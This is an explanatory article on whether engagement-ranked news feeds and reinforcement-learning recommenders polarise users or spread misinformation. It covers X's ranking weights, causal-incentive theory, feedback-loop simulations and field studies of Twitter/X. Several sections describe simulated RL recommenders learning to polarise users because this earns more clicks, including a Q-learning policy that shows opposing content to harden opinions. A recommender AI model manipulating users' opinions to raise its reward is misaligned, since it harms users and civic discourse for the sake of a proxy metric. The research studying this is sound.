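# Polarisation and misinformation as side-effects of news recommenders, and whether reinforcement learning can be constrained to avoid them

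## How news feeds are ranked, and what counts as a side-effect

A recommender chooses and orders the items a user sees. Social media platforms and many news apps use one, and most of the big platforms rank posts, videos and news links largely by predicted engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that many critics worry such ranking favours sensational and divisive material and so deepens political polarisation. Others complain that it spreads falsehoods. Either effect could occur without anyone at the platform wanting it, because the quantity the recommender maximises does not include the harm.

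Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and feedback to maximise its total reward over many steps. RL might worsen polarisation and misinformation, because a recommender trained to maximise long-term reward can increase that reward by changing its users. But RL researchers have also developed most of the methods for keeping a learning system within limits. How much of this applies to a working feed depends on how the feed selects items.

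### One feed request, step by step

X, formerly Twitter, is unusually well documented because the company has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. When a user opens the app, the software looks up the user's recent likes, replies and shares and the accounts the user follows. It then collects candidate posts from two main sources, which X (2026) describes in the README, or introductory file, of its May 2026 release. A store called Thunder supplies recent posts from followed accounts. A component called Phoenix represents the user and every post on the platform as lists of numbers, and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. The pool holds a few thousand posts, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the August 2026 code. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked or muted accounts.

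What remains goes to a transformer, the type of neural network that underlies chatbots, which X adapted from the language model Grok-1. For each post it predicts the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it, click on it, follow its author, mark it “not interested”, report it, and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

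S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here each p is the predicted probability of one kind of response and each w is its weight. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian trade-press report, lists the weights that X published in August 2026: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link, −43.2 for “not interested” and −234 for a report. The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not the number of likes or reports a post has already had, so one report does not cancel 468 likes, although many readers concluded that it does. The predicted probability of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so it needs a very large weight to affect the ranking at all.

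Two posts with invented probabilities illustrate the scoring. The first has a 10% chance of a like, 1% of a reply, 2% of a repost and 0.1% of a "not interested". It scores 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.043, or about 0.077. The second invites more argument, with a 4% chance of a like, 4% of a reply, 2% of a repost and 0.2% of a "not interested". It scores 0.02 + 0.20 + 0.02 − 0.086, or about 0.154. The second post scores twice as high, although the user is less than half as likely to like it and twice as likely to mark it "not interested".

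The software then lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author and multiplies the score by 0.75 for posts from accounts the user does not follow. It sorts the list, keeps the top 50, checks those for spam, violence and other violations, and shows 35.

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish two steps in this procedure. Predicting how a user will react is a forecasting task, and deciding how much each reaction is worth is a judgment by the platform. X has changed its weights more than once. A reply had a weight of 13.5 in the 2023 code and 5 in August 2026. Mick, an X user who reads each release, found by December that the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 and that of "not interested" had moved to −55.72, as described in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. Platforms often adjust their formulas like this, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter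 showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out about the 2023 release. So a finding about X's feed describes the formula in use at the time, and an experiment from 2023 tested a different formula from the current one.

Published code has gaps, too. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 version of X's code backwards from the finished feed and found 13 places where it depends on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. X published its weights in a separate release in August 2026, but outsiders still cannot confirm that X runs the code it published.

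### Myopic rankers, bandits and reinforcement learning

A recommender's policy is the rule it uses to pick the next item, given what it knows about the user. X's formula is in effect a myopic policy, because it ranks each post by the response the post will probably get and ignores how seeing it might change what the user does later. One or two of the weights relate indirectly to the future, since a user who follows an author will see more of that author, but the score counts only the follow itself.

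Myopic recommenders usually learn from records of past behaviour. A bandit also learns by experimenting. It sometimes shows an untested item to find out how users respond, and otherwise shows whatever has done best so far. A contextual bandit tailors this choice to the user. In the standard version, the item shown now is assumed not to affect what the user will be like at the next request.

RL drops that assumption. Its usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), and Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, set out how the parts of an MDP correspond to a media feed:

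- The state is what the recommender has on record about the user, for instance recent clicks sorted by topic and by hour or day.
- The action is the article, or bundle of articles, that it recommends.
- The reward is a number computed from engagement, say 1 for a click and 0 for none.
- The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action.
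- The discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts against an immediate one.

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the present request, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on.

Suppose a reader's record shows an interest in football. A match report has a 50% chance of a click. The first article in a series on a corruption trial has only a 40% chance, but a reader who clicks on it will want to follow the story and has a 90% chance of clicking on the next instalment. A myopic recommender shows the match report because it has the higher immediate chance of a click, and so does a bandit once it has learned the click rates. Over two requests, with the second discounted by γ, showing two match reports earns an expected 0.5 + 0.5γ clicks. Showing the trial article first, and then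 whichever article has the better chance, earns 0.4 + γ(0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 0.4 + 0.66γ. When γ exceeds 0.625, a policy that maximises this total shows the trial article first, accepting a lower chance of a click now because the reader may develop a new interest that makes later clicks more likely.

A preference shift is a change of this sort in what a user wants or believes, caused by the recommender's choices. An editor might call this one good journalism, but the arithmetic would be the same with a partisan grievance in place of the trial. This is the main reason for concern about user tampering, in which a policy changes a user's opinions because the change raises its later reward.

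The “state” covers recorded behaviour, which does not include opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends appear in the photographs. The recommender has identical data on both, yet an article on federal politics will appeal more to Alice. Similarly, a feed can shift somebody's opinions without its data identifying the shift as a change of opinion.

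### How far working feeds use reinforcement learning

The evidence that RL already runs the feeds is patchy, although much of the worry about manipulation assumes that it does. Kasirzadeh and Evans note that RL recommenders had raised engagement more than bandits or static models in published research, which gives platforms a commercial reason to adopt them, and that Facebook had begun to do so. YouTube was an early case. In 2019, Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google described a recommender they had trained for the site with REINFORCE, a basic RL method that makes a choice more probable when reward has followed it.

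*Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) describes an RL policy that engineers at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, fully launched in its live feed. The policy maximises watch time subject to constraints on other user responses, but it counts only rewards within a single session, which begins when the user opens the app and ends when the user leaves. With a discount factor of 0.95, which Cai and colleagues used in one comparison, a reward twenty videos ahead counts for about 36% of an immediate one. A gain that would appear only the following week, because the user's opinions had changed, is not counted.

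In its May 2026 README, X describes ranking as prediction, then weighting, then sorting, with no RL step. RL could still be used to train a component, but the ranking rule itself is myopic. The August code does contain a bandit that can select posts by little-known authors for a trial showing, but according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, it is off by default.

On the published evidence, X's recommender does not plan ahead, so planning can't explain any polarisation it causes. If X's feed polarises people, it probably does so through posts that provoke a strong immediate response. The planning explanation fits Kuaishou better, within a single session. Outsiders can't tell which explanation applies to platforms that keep their code and training methods private.

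### Polarisation, misinformation and side-effects

Polarisation has two easily confused meanings. Ideological polarisation is the distance between people's positions on policy, such as how high taxes should be. Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and how warmly they feel towards the other. People can disagree about nearly everything and still like each other, or hold moderate views and despise the other side. Stray and colleagues regard disagreement as a basic feature of democracy that becomes a problem when it turns into strong loyalty to one's own group and hostility to the other.

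Researchers usually measure affective polarisation with the feeling thermometer, a survey question in which people rate their warmth towards a group from 0 to 100. Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55 degrees. Stray and colleagues estimate that the gap has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades. The thermometer measures what people say they feel, not how they treat others. Researchers disagree about whether a wider gap makes people more willing to accept political violence or breaches of democratic norms.

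Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person who posts it knows that it is false. This definition is hard to apply to large numbers of posts. Li and Gao observe that researchers have no agreed definition for single claims, and that nobody has yet checked a post when it is new. They therefore judge posts by source, as most studies do, and label each one by the credibility of the website it links to. The method is fast and repeatable, but it counts an accurate story from a disreputable site as misinformation and misses a false post that links to nothing. Exposure to untrustworthy content also appears to be relatively rare, as Stray and colleagues note, so reducing it may change little for the typical user.

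A side-effect is a change in the world that the reward neither specifies nor measures. Platforms rank by engagement because it is easy to measure, as the researcher Ziv Epstein explains in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), and they treat it as a stand-in for what users care about. X's formula accounts for one kind of harm, the viewer's own displeasure, by giving reports and blocks negative weights. It applies no such penalty to a false post that pleases its readers, and it has no term for how those readers will feel about the other party a month later.

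An effect counts here as a side-effect if the platform did not aim to produce it. For example, if a platform gives extra weight to replies and gets more quarrels as a result, the quarrels are a side-effect, even if its managers find out and carry on, though that knowledge may well bear on blame. Hostility would be an aim if the platform gave extra weight to posts attacking one party in order to turn people against it. The law can require platforms to address such risks without proof of intent. According to Bekavac and Mayer's summary, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create for civic discourse and elections, among other things, and names the design of recommenders as a factor.

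User tampering counts as a side-effect because the reward has no term for the user's opinions, but RL can still favour changing those opinions when doing so raises the reward. Any remedy therefore has to work even as training keeps pushing the policy towards whatever high-reward behaviour the remedy still allows. A constraint is a limit that the policy must respect while it maximises reward, for example that no more than 2% of the articles it recommends may come from low-rated sources. A shield checks each recommendation before the user sees it and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones.

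## Theory and simulation: why a recommender can gain by polarising its users

A committed partisan is easier to serve than an undecided reader because the partisan reliably clicks on one side's stories. A recommender that maximises clicks over a long series of requests could therefore gain by making its users more partisan. Kasirzadeh and Evans trace this worry to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who raised it in 2019, and develop it into a formal argument and a simulation. They conclude that user tampering is "almost unavoidably learnable" for any commercially viable media recommender built entirely with RL.

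### The incentive as a path in a diagram

Their main tool is the causal influence diagram, a drawing of a decision problem that shows what affects what. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. An arrow into a decision shows what the decision-maker knows when making it. Any other arrow means that the first thing affects the second.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw such a diagram for a recommender that picks posts to get clicks. Arrows run from the post to the user's clicks, from the post to the user's opinions, and from the opinions to the clicks. So the recommender can get a click by showing something the user already likes, or by changing what the user likes. When a change in opinion would affect the reward in this way, Everitt and colleagues speak of an instrumental control incentive on the opinion. Formally, the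 incentive exists on a variable X if, under every optimal policy and given what the recommender knows,

E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the total reward and d is some choice other than the one the policy makes. On the left-hand side, only X changes, and everything else stays as it is under the policy's actual choice.

A recommender can have an incentive, in the technical sense, to control a user's opinions even when its best policy leaves them alone. For example, suppose a left-wing user clicks on left-wing items with probability 0.4 and on right-wing items with probability 0.1, but seeing a right-wing item annoys the user and raises the probability of a click on the next left-wing item to 0.44. The recommender chooses the first of two items, and the second is always left-wing. Its best choice is a left-wing item, which gives an expected 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 clicks. If the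 user saw that item but had the opinions of somebody who had just seen the right-wing one, the total would be 0.4 + 0.44 = 0.84. The incentive exists because these two totals differ. But actually showing the right-wing item would give only 0.1 + 0.44 = 0.54 clicks, so the best policy is still to show the left-wing one.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows for such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to a reward. The test is easy to apply because it needs no numbers, but for the same reason, as they acknowledge, it can't show how strong an incentive is. Whoever draws the diagram must also already know the causal relationships.

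Kasirzadeh and Evans extend the diagram to a series of requests. At request t the recommender has a state S_t, takes an action A_t and earns a reward R_t, which it computes by comparing S_t with the next state, S_{t+1}. A diagram with only these parts leaves out opinions altogether, and so can't explain why Alice and Bob, the two students with identical click records, respond differently to the same article. They therefore add a hidden variable, θ_t, for the interests and opinions that the record does not capture. It has an arrow to the next state, because opinions affect clicks, and receives an arrow from the previous action, because what people read can change what interests them. The result is this path:

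A_t → θ_{t+1} → S_{t+2} → R_{t+1}

A recommendation changes the user's opinions, which affect how the user responds to the next item, and the recommender receives a reward based on that response. This applies to nearly every recommendation in the series, but not to the last, because no later rewards remain.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering learnable for a recommender when a path of this kind exists, so that training could in principle find a policy that gains by changing θ. They say a learned policy exploits user tampering when it actually chooses recommendations to obtain that gain.

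Learnability is an easy condition to meet. The newspaper series on a corruption trial in the earlier example meets it, as do two cases that Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest: a recommender that shows basketball stories so that an advertisement featuring a basketball player will later get more clicks, and one that turns users into fans of a singer because posts about the singer attract many comments. The diagram identifies influence that can increase reward, but it doesn't distinguish manipulation from the ordinary way people acquire interests.

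This also explains why Kasirzadeh and Evans think learnability is so hard to avoid. A recommender that plans ahead needs a record of how the user has responded. Those responses depend on the user's opinions, which recommendations can affect, so there is a path from recommendations through opinions to later rewards. A platform could remove it by rewarding something other than user behaviour, which they consider commercially implausible, or by ignoring later rewards, which would remove the reason for using RL. The reasoning is sound, but whether training will produce a tampering policy, and whether such a policy brings enough reward to be worth finding, depends on quantities that the diagram leaves out.

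### Changing the user is not changing the reward function

AI safety researchers had already studied a problem that looks similar, called reward-function tampering. For example, an assistant might learn what its owner wants from the owner's feedback and receive reward based on its current estimate of those wants. The owner has a fixed intention that the assistant is supposed to discover. If the assistant can influence the feedback so that its estimate shifts towards something easy to satisfy, it can increase its reward without fulfilling that intention.

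In a news feed, the reward function does not change when the user's opinions do, since a click earns 1 both before and after. But the user is part of the recommender's environment, and a change in the user alters the probability that a given recommendation leads to a click. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore call user tampering a form of transition tampering.

The distinction matters because the known remedies for reward-function tampering don't carry over to recommenders. They require a condition called privacy, meaning that the protected variable has no direct effect on the next state the system observes. In a feed, the user's hidden interests must affect that state, because the recommender learns what the user likes from clicks. Without that link, it couldn't personalise the feed.

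### Myopic recommenders can shift users too

A recommender trained to maximise only the next click has no instrumental control incentive on users' opinions, because that click does not depend on how the recommendation changes them. The recommender may still change opinions as a side-effect, which Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude from their definition.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can happen. It represents a user's interest in each item, or category of items, by a number that is large and positive for enthusiasm and large and negative for aversion. The interests are degenerate if their distance from where they started grows without limit. In the weak version, they keep reaching new extremes but may come back in between. In the strong version, they eventually pass any given distance and stay beyond it.

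Jiang and colleagues proved that mild conditions are enough for weak or strong degeneracy. Roughly, degeneracy is at least weak if interest above some threshold always has a chance of rising further, and interest below it always has a chance of falling further. It is strong if, in addition, each change in interest is bounded in size and extreme interests become more extreme by at least some fixed amount on average. If a recommender never stops showing an item that meets these conditions, it can control only how fast the user's interest in that item degenerates. Even a recommender that picks items at random will eventually cause degeneracy.

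They then simulated a user who sees 5 items at a time from a pool of 100, over 5,000 steps. The more interested the user is in an item, the more likely a click. Each click moves the interest by a small amount, specific to the item and between −0.01 and 0.01, and each item that the user sees and ignores moves it by the same amount the other way. Five recommenders served this user:

- one picked items at random;
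- a greedy one knew the user's current interests exactly and showed the top five;
- two were bandits, using standard methods known as Thompson sampling and UCB;
- the last knew how strongly each item reinforced itself and showed the five strongest, which yields the most clicks in the long run.

All five recommenders shifted the user's interests. With every recommender except the random one, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five. Averaged over 30 runs, the long-run maximiser caused by far the fastest shift, followed by the greedy recommender, Thompson sampling, UCB and, a long way behind, random choice. The loop therefore occurred even without planning, though planning made it much faster.

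Random exploration, a common suggestion for breaking up filter bubbles, had a mixed effect. A little noise in the greedy recommender's ranking sped up the drift, because it showed the user strongly self-reinforcing items they had not initially liked. More noise slowed it. Combining continual exploration with a pool of items that grew at least in proportion to time slowed the drift most, because no single item came up too often. This remedy seems to suit news, which produces new articles every day, unless what reinforces itself is a category, such as stories that make the other party look bad. In that case, the pool grows only when new categories are added.

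The theorems also concern the very long run. In the simulation, a user who starts out neutral towards an item must click on it at least 460 times before the chance of another click reaches 99%, and after that, further increases in interest barely change the user's behaviour. Runaway interest in a topic is also different from hostility towards people with opposing views on it.

Later simulations model opinions more directly. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) simulates networks of 100 users with language models. Users with a recommender ended up more polarised than users who interacted only with their network neighbours, by 0.05 to 0.12 on the study's measure, depending on the recommendation method. But the recommenders also gave users more posts to read at each step, and this explains part of the difference, which shrank when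 both groups saw the same number of posts.

Users may also resist the recommender's influence. In the mathematical model of *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), users who click less as the feed pulls them away from their original views can prevent long-run drift, but they eventually stop clicking altogether.

### The Q-learning simulation

None of these models tests whether an RL policy would seek out polarisation because it pays. Kasirzadeh and Evans built theirs to do that. Their recommender makes 30 recommendations in a row to one user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and earns 1 for each click. Training draws the user at random from five types, which differ in their initial probability of clicking on each source:

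| User | Left-wing item | Centrist item | Right-wing item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each right-wing item that a left-wing user sees multiplies the user's probability of clicking on left-wing items by a random factor between 1.01 and 1.10, averaging 1.055. Left-wing items likewise make right-wing users more likely to click on right-wing items. The centrist user's click probabilities don't change. Kasirzadeh and Evans capped the click probabilities at 0.75, a limit they describe as arbitrary, because they thought a user who clicked on everything from one side would be unrealistic. They set the discount factor at 0.999, which makes the thirtieth click worth almost as much as the first.

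The recommender doesn't see the click probabilities. Its state consists of six counts, namely how many items from each source it has shown and how many of those the user clicked on. It learns by Q-learning, a standard RL method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward for taking action a in state s. After every recommendation it moves that estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state s′. Kasirzadeh and Evans avoided the deep version, which replaces the individual estimates with a neural network, because plain Q-learning provably converges on the optimal policy. A deep learner might have settled on a harmless policy even where a tampering one paid better. Strictly, the proof requires a state that includes everything relevant to what happens next, and six counts omit both the user's type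 and the order of events. The learned policy may therefore fall somewhat short of the best one.

After training, they ran the policy 10,000 times on each type of user. For both left-wing types, it went through three phases. During roughly the first quarter of the series, it mostly recommended centrist and left-wing items, and the user's responses allowed it to identify their type. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing items, which these users seldom clicked on. In the second half, it switched to left-wing items, which now drew extra clicks. With right-wing users, it did the reverse. With the centrist, whom it could not polarise, it recommended items in proportion to the user's initial preferences. The same three phases appeared with four further types of user that were not used in training.

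Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the clicks of the policy that had learned to polarise people with those of two simpler policies. One always picked sources at random. The other picked at random for the first 10 items, then always used whichever source had the best click rate so far. This second policy, which is much like a bandit, got about as many clicks as the polarising one.

Rough arithmetic for the strong-left user shows why the difference was so small. Suppose the learned policy uses 7 items to identify the user's type, half of them left-wing and half centrist, then shows 8 right-wing items and 15 left-wing ones. The first 7 items yield about 1.75 clicks and the right-wing items 0.8. By then the probability that the user clicks a left-wing item has risen to about 0.61, so the last 15 items yield about 9.2 clicks, for a total of about 11.8. A policy that showed the same first 7 items and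 then only left-wing ones would get 1.75 + 23 × 0.4, or about 11 clicks, so polarising the user gains less than one extra click over 30 items.

Kasirzadeh and Evans find it alarming that repeated training kept arriving at the tampering policy although safer policies earned nearly as much reward. But the small difference is also encouraging for anyone hoping to constrain a recommender, because the platform would lose very little reward by ruling out the harmful policy.

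Building on this idea, Carroll and colleagues examined how RL recommenders can shift users' opinions, and Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, deliberately rewarded simulated recommenders for manipulating users. Sparr cautions that the thesis is not meant to prove that such manipulation is happening or even possible with present methods.

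### Thirty recommendations, worked through

The gain is larger when the recommender already knows the user and opinions harden quickly. Take the strong-left user again and let each right-wing item multiply the left-wing click probability by 1.1, the top of the range in the simulation. The rule for updating the probability, as Kasirzadeh and Evans give it in an appendix, is

new probability = min(p × old probability, cap)

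where p is the growth factor. (The appendix prints a cap of 1.0, but the simulation used 0.75.) The rule depends only on what the recommender shows. The user does not have to click on the right-wing item, or read it, to be affected.

Showing 30 left-wing items yields 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If the recommender instead starts with seven right-wing items, the first six raise the left-wing click probability from 0.4 to 0.44, 0.48, 0.53, 0.59, 0.64 and 0.71. The seventh would raise it to 0.78, but it is capped at 0.75. Those seven items yield only 0.7 clicks in total, but the remaining 23, all left-wing, yield 23 × 0.75 = 17.25. The total is 17.95 clicks, about 50% more than from showing only left-wing items.

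In this example, it is best to start with seven right-wing items. Starting with three gives about 14.7 clicks, and starting with ten gives 16, because the last three are wasted on a user who has already reached the cap. With the average factor of 1.055, the best plan starts with 11 right-wing items and gets about 14.8 clicks.

Polarising the user yields more clicks than showing only left-wing items only if the sequence is longer than 13 items. Over n items, the seven-item version of the plan yields 0.7 + 0.75(n − 7) clicks, while left-wing items alone yield 0.4n. The two are equal at n = 13, with 5.2 clicks each. A myopic recommender that knew these probabilities would show the left-wing user only left-wing items, and in this model it would not polarise the user.

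### Whether opposing content polarises

That last result depends on the simulation's assumption that only opposing content hardens people's opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the hardening effect from research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who reported in 2018 that exposure to opposing views on Twitter can increase polarisation.

*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts the Twitter result with Levy's two-month field experiment, in which opposing news on Facebook reduced affective polarisation. The material may explain some of the difference, since Levy used news outlets. Yet even extreme outlets seem to do little harm of this kind. In *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak (2023) found few boomerang effects, in which contact with an opposing view drives people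 further from it. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that, in an experiment with 23,377 users, a feed with more content from across the political divide had no measurable effect on polarisation.

The average growth factor for real users may therefore be close to 1, or slightly below it. The argument could still hold, because the simulated policy profiles each user before it acts, and a real one might find the minority whom opposing content does enrage. To do so, however, it would have to detect in individual users an effect that experimenters have had trouble detecting in groups of thousands.

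The simulation also defines "opinion" as a probability of clicking, an assumption that gets less attention. A real person might become more hostile to the other party without reading any more partisan news, in which case the recommender would gain nothing. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) likewise assumes that users watch more when their opinions are strong and the content agrees with them. This link between opinion and engagement is plausible, but how much a recommender gains from tampering depends on how strong the link is.

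Many modellers assume instead that people are polarised by content they agree with. In the model in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), such content reinforces users' opinions and also engages them most, so a recommender that maximises engagement polarises its users without any planning. In a simulation of 100 users over 30 steps, mixing in more diverse content reduced both polarisation and engagement. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) warns in its review of the field that modelling choices critically shape what simulations find. Here, the choice affects which remedy would work. A limit on the share of like-minded items should help if agreeing content polarises users, but if opposing content does, as in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the same limit would force the recommender to show more of the content that polarises them.

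### How far ahead the policy must look

Tampering also has to increase total reward within the period over which the recommender counts rewards. One measure of this period, the policy's effective horizon, is the combined weight that a discount factor of γ gives to all later items, relative to a weight of 1 for the present item. This weight is γ/(1 − γ), which is 999 for the simulation's γ of 0.999 and 19 for the 0.95 that Kuaishou's engineers used in one comparison. With γ = 0.95, a click 100 items later counts for 0.6% as much as a click now.

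For the strong-left user, whether tampering gains clicks overall depends on the recommender's horizon and on how fast opinions change. Showing one right-wing item immediately loses the recommender 0.3 clicks, because the expected number falls from 0.4 to 0.1. If the item raises the probability of later left-wing clicks by a fraction e, it adds 0.4e to each of them. Over a long series, the recommender therefore gains only if 0.4e × γ/(1 − γ) is more than 0.3. With a discount factor of 0.999, a rise of less than 0.1% per item is enough. With 0.95, the rise must be about 4%. The simulation's average is 5.5%, so if people changed as fast as the simulated users do, Kuaishou's horizon would be long enough for tampering to gain clicks. If opinions move by only 0.1% per item, that horizon is far too short.

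Some RL news recommenders look ahead much less than that. One is *DRN*, which Guanjie Zheng and colleagues described in 2018 and which Kasirzadeh and Evans cite as a model for their own description of the state. Its designers chose a discount factor of 0.4 because it gave the best click rate, and ran the system for a month in a commercial news app. At 0.4, a reward five steps ahead counts for about 1% of its value, and a right-wing item would have to more than double the user's later left-wing clicks to be worth showing. Even this short lookahead raised the basic version's click rate from 1.00% to 1.11% in the live test. The reward also included a small bonus when users returned to the app, so *DRN* took some account of the following day, but it could hardly have learned to spend a week hardening a user's political views.

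Raising the discount factor is easier than learning from such distant rewards, as Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues at Google (2019) explain in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*. They cite evidence from real users that changes in the quality and number of advertisements gradually alter how readily people click on them, over months. More diverse recommendations on YouTube likewise produced slow, lasting changes in engagement. A policy may influence a user's hidden state over 10,000 to 100,000 steps. For a click 10,000 steps away to count even half as much as one now, the discount factor would have to be about 0.99993.

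Over that horizon, ordinary differences in how appealing items are hide the effect of any single recommendation. Mladenov and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two kinds of content. "Chocolate" gets more immediate engagement but slowly makes users less satisfied with the service, and "kale" does the opposite. Even when the recommender can observe a user's satisfaction directly, the long-run values of the two differ little. When they added noise to the recommender's reading of satisfaction and trained it ten times, the estimated values were practically indistinguishable except for the most satisfied users, and the resulting policies were very poor. They also bound the error that comes from summarising the user's history imperfectly. The bound grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ), so it loosens quickly as the horizon lengthens.

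This is a strong reason to doubt that a recommender would learn to tamper with users by slow persuasion, at least with the methods of 2019. But Mladenov and colleagues wrote the paper to offer a way round the problem, which is to make the recommender repeat the same kind of action many times before switching. The small differences then add up until the learner can tell them apart. They proved that this works, with a limited loss of reward, when the user's hidden state changes slowly enough. A recommender that compares a month of one kind of content with a month of another could learn which makes users more loyal and, by the same method, which makes them more partisan. Long horizons can also favour better content. In their model, kale is the better choice for a dissatisfied user, and only a policy that looks ahead will recommend it.

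Selection may also have the same effect as planning. Krueger and colleagues, whose research Kasirzadeh and Evans mention, studied systems that change their own population of users, either by attracting people who are easy to please or by altering existing users. They used population-based training, in which many learners run side by side and the better performers replace the worse. A platform does something similar when it tests several rankers on different groups of users for some months and keeps the one with the highest engagement. Even if every ranker is myopic, the winner might have won partly by changing its users' opinions. The discount factor does not limit this process, though the test can select only among the rankers that engineers have entered.

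## Observation of working feeds: what engagement ranking promotes

X's recommender scores each post by the immediate response it will probably get. If such a feed does harm, the first sign should be the kind of post it promotes. Researchers can study this without a platform's help by recording a user's feed and comparing it with what that user would have seen under another ranking rule.

### Twitter's ranking and a chronological feed

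Milli, Carroll and colleagues made such a comparison for 806 US users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025). For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in the personalised timeline and the ten newest tweets from the accounts the user followed. Participants rated the two sets mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also judged how partisan and hostile it was, and said whether it made them feel better or worse about each political side.

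The table gives the average difference between the two timelines in standard deviations (SD), the usual measure of how widely ratings vary.

| Rating | Ranked timeline minus chronological timeline (SD) |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Reader's anger, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's anger, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
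| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.24 SD would mean that the tweet from the ranked timeline was more partisan in about 57% of random pairs, and a difference of 0.75 SD would mean that it was angrier in about 70%. So Twitter's ranking strongly favoured angry political tweets, and more mildly favoured partisan and hostile ones. The language model GPT-4 gave the same tweets similar ratings, which makes it less likely that the pattern came from the participants' own political bias.

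Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline. Participants slightly preferred its tweets overall, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological timeline. On politics, at least, a recommender that learns from behaviour did not match people's stated preferences.

Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline from the same set of about twenty tweets per user, using the ten that the user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's, but almost all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, tweets from the other side became rarer, and readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those under Twitter's ranking. A feed that gives people what they ask for may be more pleasant without being any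 less polarising. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostile content fell sharply and the reader's own side gained no extra space. A platform can choose from thousands of posts, not twenty, and might do better still by finding civil ones from the other side.

Participants gave their ratings just after reading each tweet, so the −0.17 SD reflects an immediate reaction that may have faded within hours. Participants were also younger and more Democratic than US Twitter users overall.

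### Values and replies on X

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared X's ranking with what its users say they care about. They chose 715 active US users to match the national mix of ethnicity, gender and party. In September and October 2024, these participants installed a browser extension that collected their "For You" feed and the posts available from accounts they followed. A language model labelled each post for 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and societal security, and participants stated how much each value mattered to them.

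For each participant, the researchers compared rankings of the 19 values, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation with users' own values was 0.30 for the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 for the values that made a post more likely to reach the "For You" feed. People tended to follow accounts that shared their values, while X's ranking tended to favour posts that matched those values less well. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

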